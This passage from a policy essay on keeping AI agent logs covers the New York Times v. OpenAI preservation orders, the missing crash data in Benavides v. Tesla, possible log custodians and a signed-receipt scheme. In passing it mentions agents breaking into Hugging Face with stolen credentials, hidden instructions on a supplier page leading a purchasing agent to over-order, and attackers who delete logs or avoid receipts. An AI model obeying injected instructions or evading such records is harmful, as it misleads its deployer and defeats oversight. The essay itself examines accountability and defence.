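| A warning that the target was real did not stop Mythos 5 | The original set-up and continued access to the model | Partly, while the model is still on sale |

The detailed accounts of why agents acted as they did relied on records and model access that few deployers have. A retention duty on deployers alone would not make those records or that access available, because a firm cannot keep reasoning or training records it never received. Providers would need a separate duty to keep these records and give investigators access to them.

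By contrast, a duty on ordinary firms to keep logs could preserve the kind of evidence that linked the attack to OpenAI. A firm can log which credentials its agents use, which accounts and addresses they contact, and when. Another company could use those records to find out whom to call, which Hugging Face did not know for the first week.

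## Retention by court order in the New York Times case against OpenAI

Records can link an agent to its owner only if the owner has not deleted them, and most US firms have no statutory duty to keep their agents' logs. Firms usually stop deleting records because they have been sued or expect to be. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023, and other news organisations have since joined the case (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The disputed records are mostly people's conversations with ChatGPT, but the court has had to weigh many of the objections that a duty to keep agent logs would face.

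### When the duty to preserve begins

The publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), quote the usual test from *Fujitsu v. Federal Express*, a 2001 appeals court decision. A party must preserve evidence once it has notice that the evidence is relevant to litigation, or should know that it may be relevant to future litigation. It must then suspend routine deletion, a step lawyers call a litigation hold.

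Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets the consequences of losing electronic information. A court works through it roughly as follows:

1. Should the party have preserved the information, because litigation was under way or foreseeable?
2. Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps?
3. Can anyone restore or replace it? If so, the rule provides no remedy.
4. Did the loss harm the other side? If so, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm.
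5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? If so, the court can presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury to do the same, or even decide the case against that party.

Allman (2024) stresses that the severe measures in the last step require specific intent. The drafters of the 2015 text worried that companies kept too much. In their note, which e-Discovery Team reproduces, they complained that inconsistent standards had led litigants to spend too much effort and money on preservation. A firm that deletes its agents' logs every 30 days, before it has reason to expect a dispute, therefore risks nothing under this rule.

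Suppose the purchasing agent orders 1,000 parts on 1 March, and its provider deletes records after 30 days. The firm notices the mistake only when the parts arrive on 5 April. The firm should then preserve whatever records it has, but the provider deleted its copy on 31 March. Even if the provider still had its copy, it would generally have no duty to preserve it for a lawsuit between the firm and the supplier until it received a subpoena.

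The Times was in a much better position, because OpenAI knew about the lawsuit from the first day. On 23 January 2024, the newspaper also asked OpenAI in writing to preserve ChatGPT's outputs. But the court's order to keep the conversations OpenAI was deleting came on 13 May 2025, 503 days after the Times sued. Because OpenAI erased deleted conversations after 30 days, most of what users had deleted before mid-April 2025 was probably gone.

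The parties disagree about whether OpenAI should have kept these conversations without an order. According to the publishers, OpenAI deleted billions of consumer conversations after the suit began, along with virtually all of its API logs. (Other companies' software, including many agents, uses the API to send requests to OpenAI's models.) OpenAI (2025) answered in a brief that users had chosen to delete their conversations, that it still had many billions of others, and that a duty to preserve has never covered every document. Both sides were relying on established law, under which the duty existed but its scope was uncertain. The deletions continued while they argued about it.

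### The order of May 2025

When the Times asked for a preservation order in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had still not committed to doing so, and the publishers had given her figures suggesting that the volume of deleted conversations was significant. Wang's *Order* (2025), which applied only from the day it was issued, directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

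Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, set out which of OpenAI's services the order covered.

| Service | When OpenAI normally deletes content | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Within 30 days of a user deleting a chat | Yes |
| API | 30 days after the request, for OpenAI's logs | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | On a schedule the customer's administrators control | No |
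| API under a zero-data-retention contract | Immediately, because OpenAI never stores it | No |

The order therefore covered a small firm that built a purchasing agent on the ordinary API but not a large firm with a zero-retention contract, even though the large firm's agents might well have more money to spend.

OpenAI argued that the deleted conversations could add nothing, since it had kept so many others. Wang answered in her second *Order* (2025), issued three days later, with a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get round the Times' paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If such users delete more than others do, a sample of the surviving conversations will understate the copying. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order and said it was a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete conversations because they were infringing copyright,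 according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The judges' concern applies more strongly to agents. An employee who told an agent to do something improper has an obvious reason to delete that session. If the employee deletes it, the firm loses the only relevant record, even if it still has thousands of harmless sessions on file.

OpenAI proposed a fair test of the judges' assumption. It offered two anonymised random samples, one of conversations it normally kept and one that also included conversations it would have deleted, so that experts could compare them. It also offered to preserve the future conversations of any account that the publishers could show had produced relevant outputs. The publishers rejected the proposal. The offer to preserve specific accounts would have been difficult for them to use, because they needed the logs to find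 those accounts.

### From all conversations to selected accounts

Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that Wang told the parties in late May that the order was "not forever". It lasted about four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the general duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts associated with 89 listed web domains, many of them apparently news sites.

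Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, advise companies to seek this kind of outcome, with limits by region, user group and time. This is sensible, and close to OpenAI's May proposal to preserve selected accounts. But the publishers could name domains only once they knew roughly where to look. Narrowing what must be preserved would often be easier after an agent incident, because the injured party usually knows the date, account and transaction.

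### The sample of 20 million conversations

Preserving records is separate from handing them over. The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI later refused to hand over the full sample, objecting in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) to giving the publishers 20 million private conversations. News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "a pretext".

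Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He found that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the conversations' relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). According to National Law Review (2026), OpenAI had to produce the whole sample, not only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

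In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the logs. They allege that more than a million conversations chosen for the sample were lost to continuing deletions while the preservation order was in force, and that OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. They also allege that OpenAI claimed it could not search its logs when it already had tools to search them and a set of 78 million conversations with personal details removed. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs.

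OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026) and said they were complaining about routine discovery practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* accuses the Times of deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November.

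### Private text and users' deletion requests

OpenAI's privacy objection is serious. In its May 2025 brief, OpenAI points out that people give ChatGPT their household budgets, wedding vows and business plans. The publishers estimate that 0.006% of the data, or about one conversation in 17,000, might be relevant, and OpenAI considers that estimate too high. The order also overrode the deletion requests of users whose conversations were not relevant.

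A duty limited to agents that spend money, send messages or change files would avoid much of this problem. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical worry has a stronger claim to have the conversation deleted than a firm has to have a purchase record deleted. The law could also require firms to keep a few fields, such as the tool, recipient, amount, time and approval, for a long time and the full text for a shorter time. The Hugging Face investigation supports this approach, since a few short identifiers were enough to connect the incidents. But those fields would not have preserved the hidden instructions on the supplier's page, so a firm that discovered its mistake after the full text was deleted would know what its agent did but might never learn why.

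Redaction can remove too much. OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, applied by an AI tool. Wang put this at more than a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". Five weeks later OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions, which it could do only because it still had the originals. Firms should therefore redact the copy they hand over and leave the stored log intact. Redaction can also remove too little, because details such as a job and a home town can identify a conversation's author even without a name. OpenAI's December memorandum cites a 2010 law review article on the failure of anonymisation.

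Sealed storage protects the original. Lightcap says OpenAI kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations. This is the company's own description, but it suggests that a provider can set up such a system quickly. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would not give the sealed data to the Times, the court or anyone else "at this time".

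Stein considered users' privacy interest in the 20 million conversations weaker than that of people whose phones the government had tapped. The users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. A court might reason similarly about logs that a firm keeps under a statute. If legislators want the logs used only to investigate incidents, they should say so in the law and specify when a court may make an exception.

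Any large store of logs is also a target for thieves, and agent logs can contain passwords and access tokens. Firms can reduce this risk by logging a fingerprint of each credential instead of the credential. Two companies could still match the fingerprints, as Hugging Face and OpenAI matched credentials, and nobody could realistically guess a long random token from its fingerprint.

### Storage and search costs

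OpenAI told the court that preserving everything would take significant money and new infrastructure. The publishers replied that OpenAI already kept "tens of billions" of conversations in the ordinary course of business, according to MediaPost. That is a persuasive answer on storage, but it leaves out the work of separating data that a system would normally delete. OpenAI's cost estimates are blacked out in the public version of the sanctions motion, so outsiders cannot judge them. For agents, Sharif's estimate of a few gigabytes a year suggests the narrow fields would be cheap to store. The full text of every web page an agent reads would take up much more space.

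Finding and reviewing the right records seems to have cost more than storing them. OpenAI says it spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" producing evidence in the case. The publishers count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings before they requested sanctions. They say OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations, which made them unsearchable, and that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs.

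A retention law could avoid some of this expense by requiring firms to keep logs searchable, as SEC Rule 17a-4 does for broker-dealers, and to keep a description of every field. Under Section 12 of UETA, a firm could argue that a compressed archive is still "accessible".

### The conflict with European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). An order to keep everything until further notice is hard to reconcile with both principles. A company may keep personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only if EU or member state law imposes that obligation. A New York court order or a US state statute would not qualify, so the company would need another legal ground,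 such as a legitimate interest in defending a claim.

The October 2025 agreement dealt with the conflict by excluding European data. A US state could do the same, but there would then be a gap in the evidence whenever an American firm's agent dealt with European customers. It would be better to require firms to keep logs for a short fixed period and a stated purpose, and to extend that period only for records connected to an incident. The AI Act's six-month minimum suggests that European legislators consider a limited logging duty compatible with data protection, though data protection law can override the minimum.

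Some evidence suggests that companies could operate such a system. According to the publishers' sanctions motion, OpenAI keeps its output logs in searchable 30-day tables before deleting or compressing them, and it searched an extended set of those tables for a court-ordered sampling exercise. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced a plan in August 2026 to require 30-day retention for its most capable models. Anthropic expected the plan to be unpopular with customers but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. Thirty days may be enough to detect an attack in progress, but would have been too short for several of the incidents that OpenAI discovered months later.

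### A standing duty instead of an emergency order

A standing duty to keep logs would begin when the agent acts, so the purchasing firm would still have its log on 5 April, and the provider would too if the duty covered it. The duty would also protect people who cannot afford a long fight over preservation. O'Brien and Noveck report that the Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies. A small supplier in a dispute over 900 unwanted parts would probably give up long before it obtained a preservation order.

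Six months would be a reasonable default for the full text, since it would have covered the discovery delays in the OpenAI incidents with known dates. The narrow fields could be kept longer. The extension should start when the firm learns of an incident or receives written notice from someone the agent may have harmed. If the extension depended only on the firm's judgement, the firm could avoid it by not investigating. The notice should have to identify a transaction, account or time, so that a vague complaint could not force a firm to keep its entire archive.

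A law requiring AI agent logs would need its own penalty, because a firm that illegally deleted its logs before anyone expected litigation might face no consequences under Rule 37(e). According to the drafters' note to that rule, a separate legal duty to keep information does not by itself create a duty to keep it for a particular lawsuit.

The main risk is that a standing duty would create large stores of sensitive text about people who will never be involved in a dispute. The May 2025 order did this too, but only for one company and for less than five months. Under a standing duty, thousands of small firms would have to secure such logs, and many would do it worse than OpenAI. Some might also treat the end of the six months as permission to delete everything, even when they expected a lawsuit. The statute should therefore state that the ordinary duty to preserve evidence still applies.

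## Who may hold an agent's log for the deployer

Small firms that couldn't secure their own logs would probably leave them with a supplier, as Section 12(c) allows. The obvious choice is the company that provides the agent, but it may also have caused an incident under investigation. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal car crash in Florida, Tesla held the best evidence of what its software had done but said it did not have the data. The victims' lawyers eventually recovered it from the wrecked car.

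For many AI agents, one company writes the software, designs the log and stores it. Tesla does the same for Autopilot, which helps a driver steer and control speed. Autopilot isn't an AI agent, because it does not carry out tasks through software tools.

### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee drove his Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph on 25 April 2019 while he bent to look for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee said he had been using Autopilot.

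The car's computer packed its records of the crash into one file, which Tesla calls a snapshot. Electrek (2025) reports that the car sent it to Tesla's servers within about three minutes. Tesla can use a snapshot to make a video of what the car's systems detected and did before a crash. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that after Tesla's system confirmed receiving the file, the car marked its own copy for deletion. This was standard practice, and it left Tesla with the only copy that anyone was meant to keep.

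A Florida Highway Patrol investigator contacted Tesla's lawyer on 23 May 2019. In June he took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. He testified that a technician there told him the file was corrupted. He had no easy way to check. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) calls Tesla the "sole custodian" of what the car had recorded, because Tesla stored the data in its own format, which investigators needed its help to read.

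Benavides Leon's sister sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what followed. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found the forward camera's video and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It had searched its index for an identifier for the car's computer and another for the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

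In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker advising the plaintiffs objected because starting the computer could overwrite the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

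Judge Beth Bloom found in April 2025 that Tesla "possessed the snapshot package on its servers all along". The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file and trying to destroy it, while Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Bloom found negligence but not enough evidence of intent. She refused to punish Tesla by deciding the case against it, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data.

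It is still unclear what happened to the copy on Tesla's servers. Thadani and Siddiqui cite testimony from a Tesla engineer that someone at the company probably took "affirmative action to delete" it. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data. Both could be true if someone removed the file's index entry but left the file in storage. That would also explain the failed search, but Bloom's order contains no such finding.

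In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and awarded $243 million against it. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Stempel, 2026, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or reduce the $200 million in punitive damages.

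### Why nobody found the snapshot sooner

If Bloom is right, the evidence stayed hidden for years even though no one meant to hide it. Rules that punish only deliberate destruction would leave much of that risk unaddressed. A custodian whom the evidence could hurt has less reason to search again after a first search finds nothing, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a search was thorough.

The plaintiffs could compel Tesla to produce its log data, but this did not help them much. They went to two hearings, and Tesla told the court it had already produced all the log data it had. A court order to hand over a file achieves little if the company believes, or says it believes, that the file does not exist. The confirmation stored on the car's own computer, a record outside Tesla's control, settled the matter.

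That record survived by luck. The car had marked its copy of the snapshot for deletion, and the police could have thrown the computers away when they closed the case. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract the file from a similar crash today.

Section 12 might not have helped either. Because the snapshot was on Tesla's servers throughout, a company in Tesla's position could argue that the file was "accessible" and that its staff had searched for it incorrectly. A law on agent logs should require the custodian to be able to find a run from its date, account or transaction number.

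An independent copy might have helped Tesla too. Its lawyer told the jury that the snapshot was "an amazingly helpful piece of information", because it showed that McGee had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer thought it showed that the car had failed to warn him. But the jury also heard about the missing data. In its motion, Tesla complained that three witnesses had testified about nothing else, and quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts as saying that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Bloom had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages. If the expert is right, Tesla had to pay punitive damages because it was the only custodian of evidence that it says supported its case.

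### Six possible custodians

A firm that uses an agent could keep the log itself or have any of five other parties keep it. None of them can see everything the agent does, and most could be at fault in some incidents.

| Custodian | What it can see | What it might leave out | Who can obtain the log | If it closes or the contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its instructions and approvals, and whatever the harness saves | Its own mistakes; anything staff did outside its systems | Its opponent in a lawsuit; a regulator with power over it | The log may disappear with the firm |
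| Agent vendor | Full prompts and tool calls, if it runs the harness | Faults in the harness or its filters | The deployer, if the contract says so; others by lawsuit or subpoena | The account closes, perhaps with the log inside |
| Model provider | Requests, replies and full reasoning | Faults in the model; actions that never return to the model | As for the vendor | It may already have deleted the log |
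| Cloud or archive company | Only what others send it | Very little by choice, but it may not notice gaps | The deployer; others by subpoena | It may delete the log over unpaid fees |
| Service that received the action | The request as it arrived, and its own response | Faults in its own website or software | Its opponent in a lawsuit; others by subpoena | It follows its own schedule, since the deployer may have no contract for the records |
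| Public body | Only what the law requires others to send | The same gaps as the sender | Courts, and investigators the law names | A successor body usually takes over |

The deployer is best placed to keep evidence of who had authority to act. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, want investigators to have the organisational context of an incident as well as the technical logs. That context includes changes made after deployment, documented safeguards, and how staff approve actions or raise concerns. In the purchasing case, only the firm would know whether its manager was allowed to approve an order for 1,000 parts.

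But Sidhu and colleagues warn that deployers may not be able to sufficiently monitor some information, such as the context windows that users supply. (A context window is the text a model processes when it responds.) If an employee pastes a supplier's catalogue into an agent that the vendor hosts, the text may go straight to the vendor, and the firm might not receive a copy of what the agent read. A duty on deployers to keep logs would work only if vendors had to give them that text.

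The agent vendor is the closest equivalent to Tesla. It often has the fullest technical record, so banning it from holding the log would be impractical and would waste good evidence. But letting it hold the only copy is dangerous, because the deployer would then rely on the vendor to find evidence against the vendor.

A cloud or archive company has less to gain from the outcome, though the deployer pays it. An archive would have worked well in the Tesla case, because the car could have sent the same file to Tesla and to the archive, which would not have needed to understand the contents. But an archive can't tell whether the sender left something out, and its copy is of little use if nobody but the sender can read the format.

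The service that received the action can keep a second record of it, but it may also be a party to the dispute, as Railway was after the deletion of PocketOS's database. In the purchasing case, the supplier can confirm that it received an order for 1,000 parts, but it has a reason not to keep the version of its page that contained the hidden instructions.

A public body is the most likely to outlast a dispute. The Highway Patrol kept the car's computers for five years and, according to Kushner, the plaintiffs retrieved them by subpoena. But the police never managed to read the file, so possession alone was not enough. Sending every firm's agent logs to the state would also create a huge store of private text that could be stolen or used for purposes unrelated to incidents. A public body would be better suited to hold checkpoints, which reveal almost nothing, and the logs of serious incidents.

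Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread across partner companies, cloud providers, developers and the applications that use a model's output. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A custodian that suspended deletion only when its own alarms went off could therefore lose records of many incidents.

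### Deletion periods and zero-retention contracts

Model providers usually don't keep customers' records long enough to be the sole custodian. For example, a firm that relied on OpenAI's standard 30-day API logs to meet a duty to keep logs for six months would be in breach from the 31st day.

Thirty days also leaves little time for anyone to object to a record's deletion. In the Tesla case, the police investigator first contacted the company's lawyer 28 days after the crash. A custodian with a 30-day schedule would have had two days to find the right record and suspend its deletion. The families first sued Tesla almost two years after the crash, so a six-month period would have helped them only if the police inquiry had extended it.

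The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had persuaded the investigator not to ask for the snapshot, though Bloom was not convinced that Tesla had wilfully withheld information. Outsiders often do not know which files exist or what a company calls them, so someone who sends a notice to stop deletion should not have to name the right file.

Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider stores no requests or replies. These contracts appeal to hospitals, banks and law firms, which have good reasons not to leave confidential text with a supplier. They also avoid the problem of the log being held by a provider with a stake in its contents. But nobody else then has a copy that can be used to check the firm's own log. Under such a contract, Dai and colleagues could not have checked their ledger against OpenAI's copies.

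A provider could help without storing any text. It could sign a numbered fingerprint of each request and reply, and return the signature with the reply. The firm would keep the signed fingerprints with its log. An investigator could confirm that nobody had edited a reply, and could spot a missing call from a gap in the numbers. The firm could still drop the last few calls of a session, so the provider would need to keep a running count for each session. This would cost very little and would let the provider keep a promise not to store customers' content.

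### Who can read the model's reasoning

Gruber and Hilgert found that deployers receive the reasoning of current flagship models only as a summary and an encrypted block. The summary may omit the one sentence an investigator needs. Custody of the full text is divided, because the deployer can store the block but the provider has the key. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider can decrypt the block only if the deployer has kept it.

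A law could use this division by requiring the deployer to keep the block and the provider to keep the key for the same period. The provider would decrypt the block only for an investigator or a court. As long as the encryption reveals any alteration, the deployer could not edit the reasoning undetected, and the provider could not rewrite it without creating a mismatch with the deployer's stored block. The investigator would still need to check the decryption, for example by having an independent expert do it with the provider's key.

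Providers would probably object that full reasoning contains trade secrets and could help competitors copy their models. That is a good reason to limit who can read the reasoning, but not a strong one for letting the only readable copy disappear. The reasoning may also be misleading about why the agent acted, so a legislature that wants to avoid a long dispute with providers should prioritize preserving the arguments and results of tool calls.

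### Receipts from the service that received the action

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a way to get evidence from the receiving service without relying on it to store a log for the deployer. The service signs a receipt for each action and publishes it in encrypted form. Figuera's version of the scheme is called Sello. For the purchasing agent, it would work like this:

1. The firm creates two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to the firm, but only the firm's private key can decrypt it.
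2. The agent receives a token, a signed digital pass that it presents to each service. The token contains the firm's public key and the addresses of the public logs that will hold its receipts.
3. The agent sends its order to the supplier with the token. The supplier checks the token's signature, so an attacker cannot substitute a different public key.
4. The supplier writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, whether the action succeeded, and fingerprints of the order and of its own response.
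5. The supplier encrypts the receipt with the firm's public key and signs the result with a key of its own.
6. The supplier publishes the signed receipt in an append-only public log. Independent witnesses also sign the state of the log, which makes later changes to it detectable.
7. The firm searches the log using a fingerprint of the token, checks the supplier's signature and decrypts the receipt.

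Whoever runs the agent doesn't have the supplier's signing key and so cannot forge a receipt. Figuera assumes an attacker who controls the agent, the computers it runs on and the operator's monitoring tools. This attacker can delete every local log but cannot produce a valid receipt for an action the supplier never saw.

If an employee changed 1,000 to 100 in the firm's log, the altered order would no longer match the fingerprint in the supplier's receipt. The fingerprint of the supplier's response could be even more useful. If the supplier issued a receipt when the agent opened the supplier's web page, and the firm had kept the page's text, the firm could prove that the supplier's server had sent the hidden instructions.

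Sello differs from most of the systems Figuera compares it with in where the signing key is held. In several of those systems, the agent's platform or a gateway the operator controls signs the receipts, so the operator could sign a false record. Signet, the most similar system, lets the receiving server sign its responses with its own key but does not publish them in a public log. A law that accepted signed receipts as independent evidence should therefore specify who may hold the signing key.

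#### Privacy and the firm's private key

In Sello, the log's operator sees only encrypted receipts, and even a decrypted receipt contains fingerprints instead of the order itself. But each receipt has a publicly readable header with the fingerprint of the token and an identifier for the service's key. A competitor could probably count the receipts a supplier had issued and group them by token, though it could not read the orders.

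The firm must still keep its own copy of the supplier's page, because it cannot recover the text from a fingerprint. Services may add their own fields, so a supplier could include the quantity and price in readable form inside the encrypted receipt. A statute should require suppliers to do this for purchases and payments.

Figuera designed the scheme to protect an agent's owner from a dishonest operator. An investigator often has to guard against the owner instead, because the owner is the firm under investigation. Only the firm's private key can open the receipts, and if the firm loses the key, its past receipts become unreadable. Figuera's first version omits key escrow, in which someone else holds a spare key, so a firm could claim to have lost its key after an incident. Receipts would meet a retention duty only if the firm had to deposit a spare key with someone independent, or if the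 service also encrypted each receipt to a second key that a court could use.

#### Services that do not take part

Figuera says that services today have no reason to issue receipts. A supplier would have to add software, manage a signing key and create evidence that someone might use against it. Until many services issue receipts, most of an agent's actions would have none.

An agent can also avoid receipts by not using the services that issue them, which Figuera calls the suppression attack. A service could collude with the operator and sign a false receipt, or fail to publish one. A missing receipt therefore doesn't prove that nothing happened. The scheme becomes stronger as an agent deals with more independent services, because they would all have to collude.

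The agents that broke into Hugging Face used login details stolen from its users. If those details had been Sello tokens, Hugging Face would have encrypted the receipts to the users' keys and sent none to OpenAI. But the users would have received receipts for actions they had not taken, and an alert user might have reported them.

Figuera's microbenchmarks measure how quickly software can perform the cryptographic operations that create and check receipts. They do not show whether receipts would help investigators reconstruct a real incident, or whether companies would agree to issue them. Law could give companies some of the missing incentive to do so. Payment companies and email services would be sensible places to start, since a fairly small number of them handle many of the actions that can cause serious harm, and they already keep detailed records.

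### Conditions for a custodian with an interest in the outcome

Section 12(c) sets no qualifications for a custodian. This is adequate for cancelled cheques stored in a warehouse, because the warehouse operator has no stake in what the cheques say. A version of the clause for agent logs should apply extra conditions to any custodian that supplied the model, the harness or a tool the agent used, or that belongs to the same corporate group as such a supplier.

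1. **A second holder.** Someone outside the custodian's control must hold regular checkpoints and a short record of each consequential action, including the recipient, amount, time and approval. Tesla had no such counterpart, apart from a computer in a police store.
2. **No deletion on upload.** The deployer's copy must stay in place until the deployer has retrieved and opened the custodian's copy. An automatic message that the file arrived is not enough.
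3. **A readable format.** The custodian must supply whatever software or key an independent expert needs to read the log.
4. **A documented search.** If the custodian says it has no record, it must state which systems and identifiers it searched, and let an expert repeat the search.
5. **Suspension of deletion on notice.** A notice from the deployer, an investigator or a person the agent may have harmed must stop deletion if it identifies the event.
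6. **Transfer at the end.** When the contract ends or the custodian fails, the log must go to the deployer or a named successor. The undertakings that the SEC requires from broker-dealers' record keepers are a good model.

The custodian should owe these duties directly, as well as through its contract with the deployer. A small firm has little chance of negotiating them with a large provider, and a person harmed by the firm's agent has no contract with the provider.

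The penalty must not depend on proof of intent. Bloom's order was reasonable for the case before her, since the plaintiffs had all the data three months before trial. But if the police had discarded the computers, the plaintiffs would have gone to trial without the snapshot, and probably nobody would have learned that Tesla had it. A statute could shift the burden of proof when an interested custodian fails to produce a log it had a duty to keep. For example, if the missing entry would have shown whether a filter examined the supplier's page, the vendor would have to prove that the filter did.

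That rule could be harsh on a vendor that lost a log by accident. But the burden would shift only if no reliable copy survived, so the vendor could protect itself by paying for an independent copy. This would put the cost on the company best placed to arrange the copy, and the purchasing firm would not have to find an archive, negotiate access or test the format.
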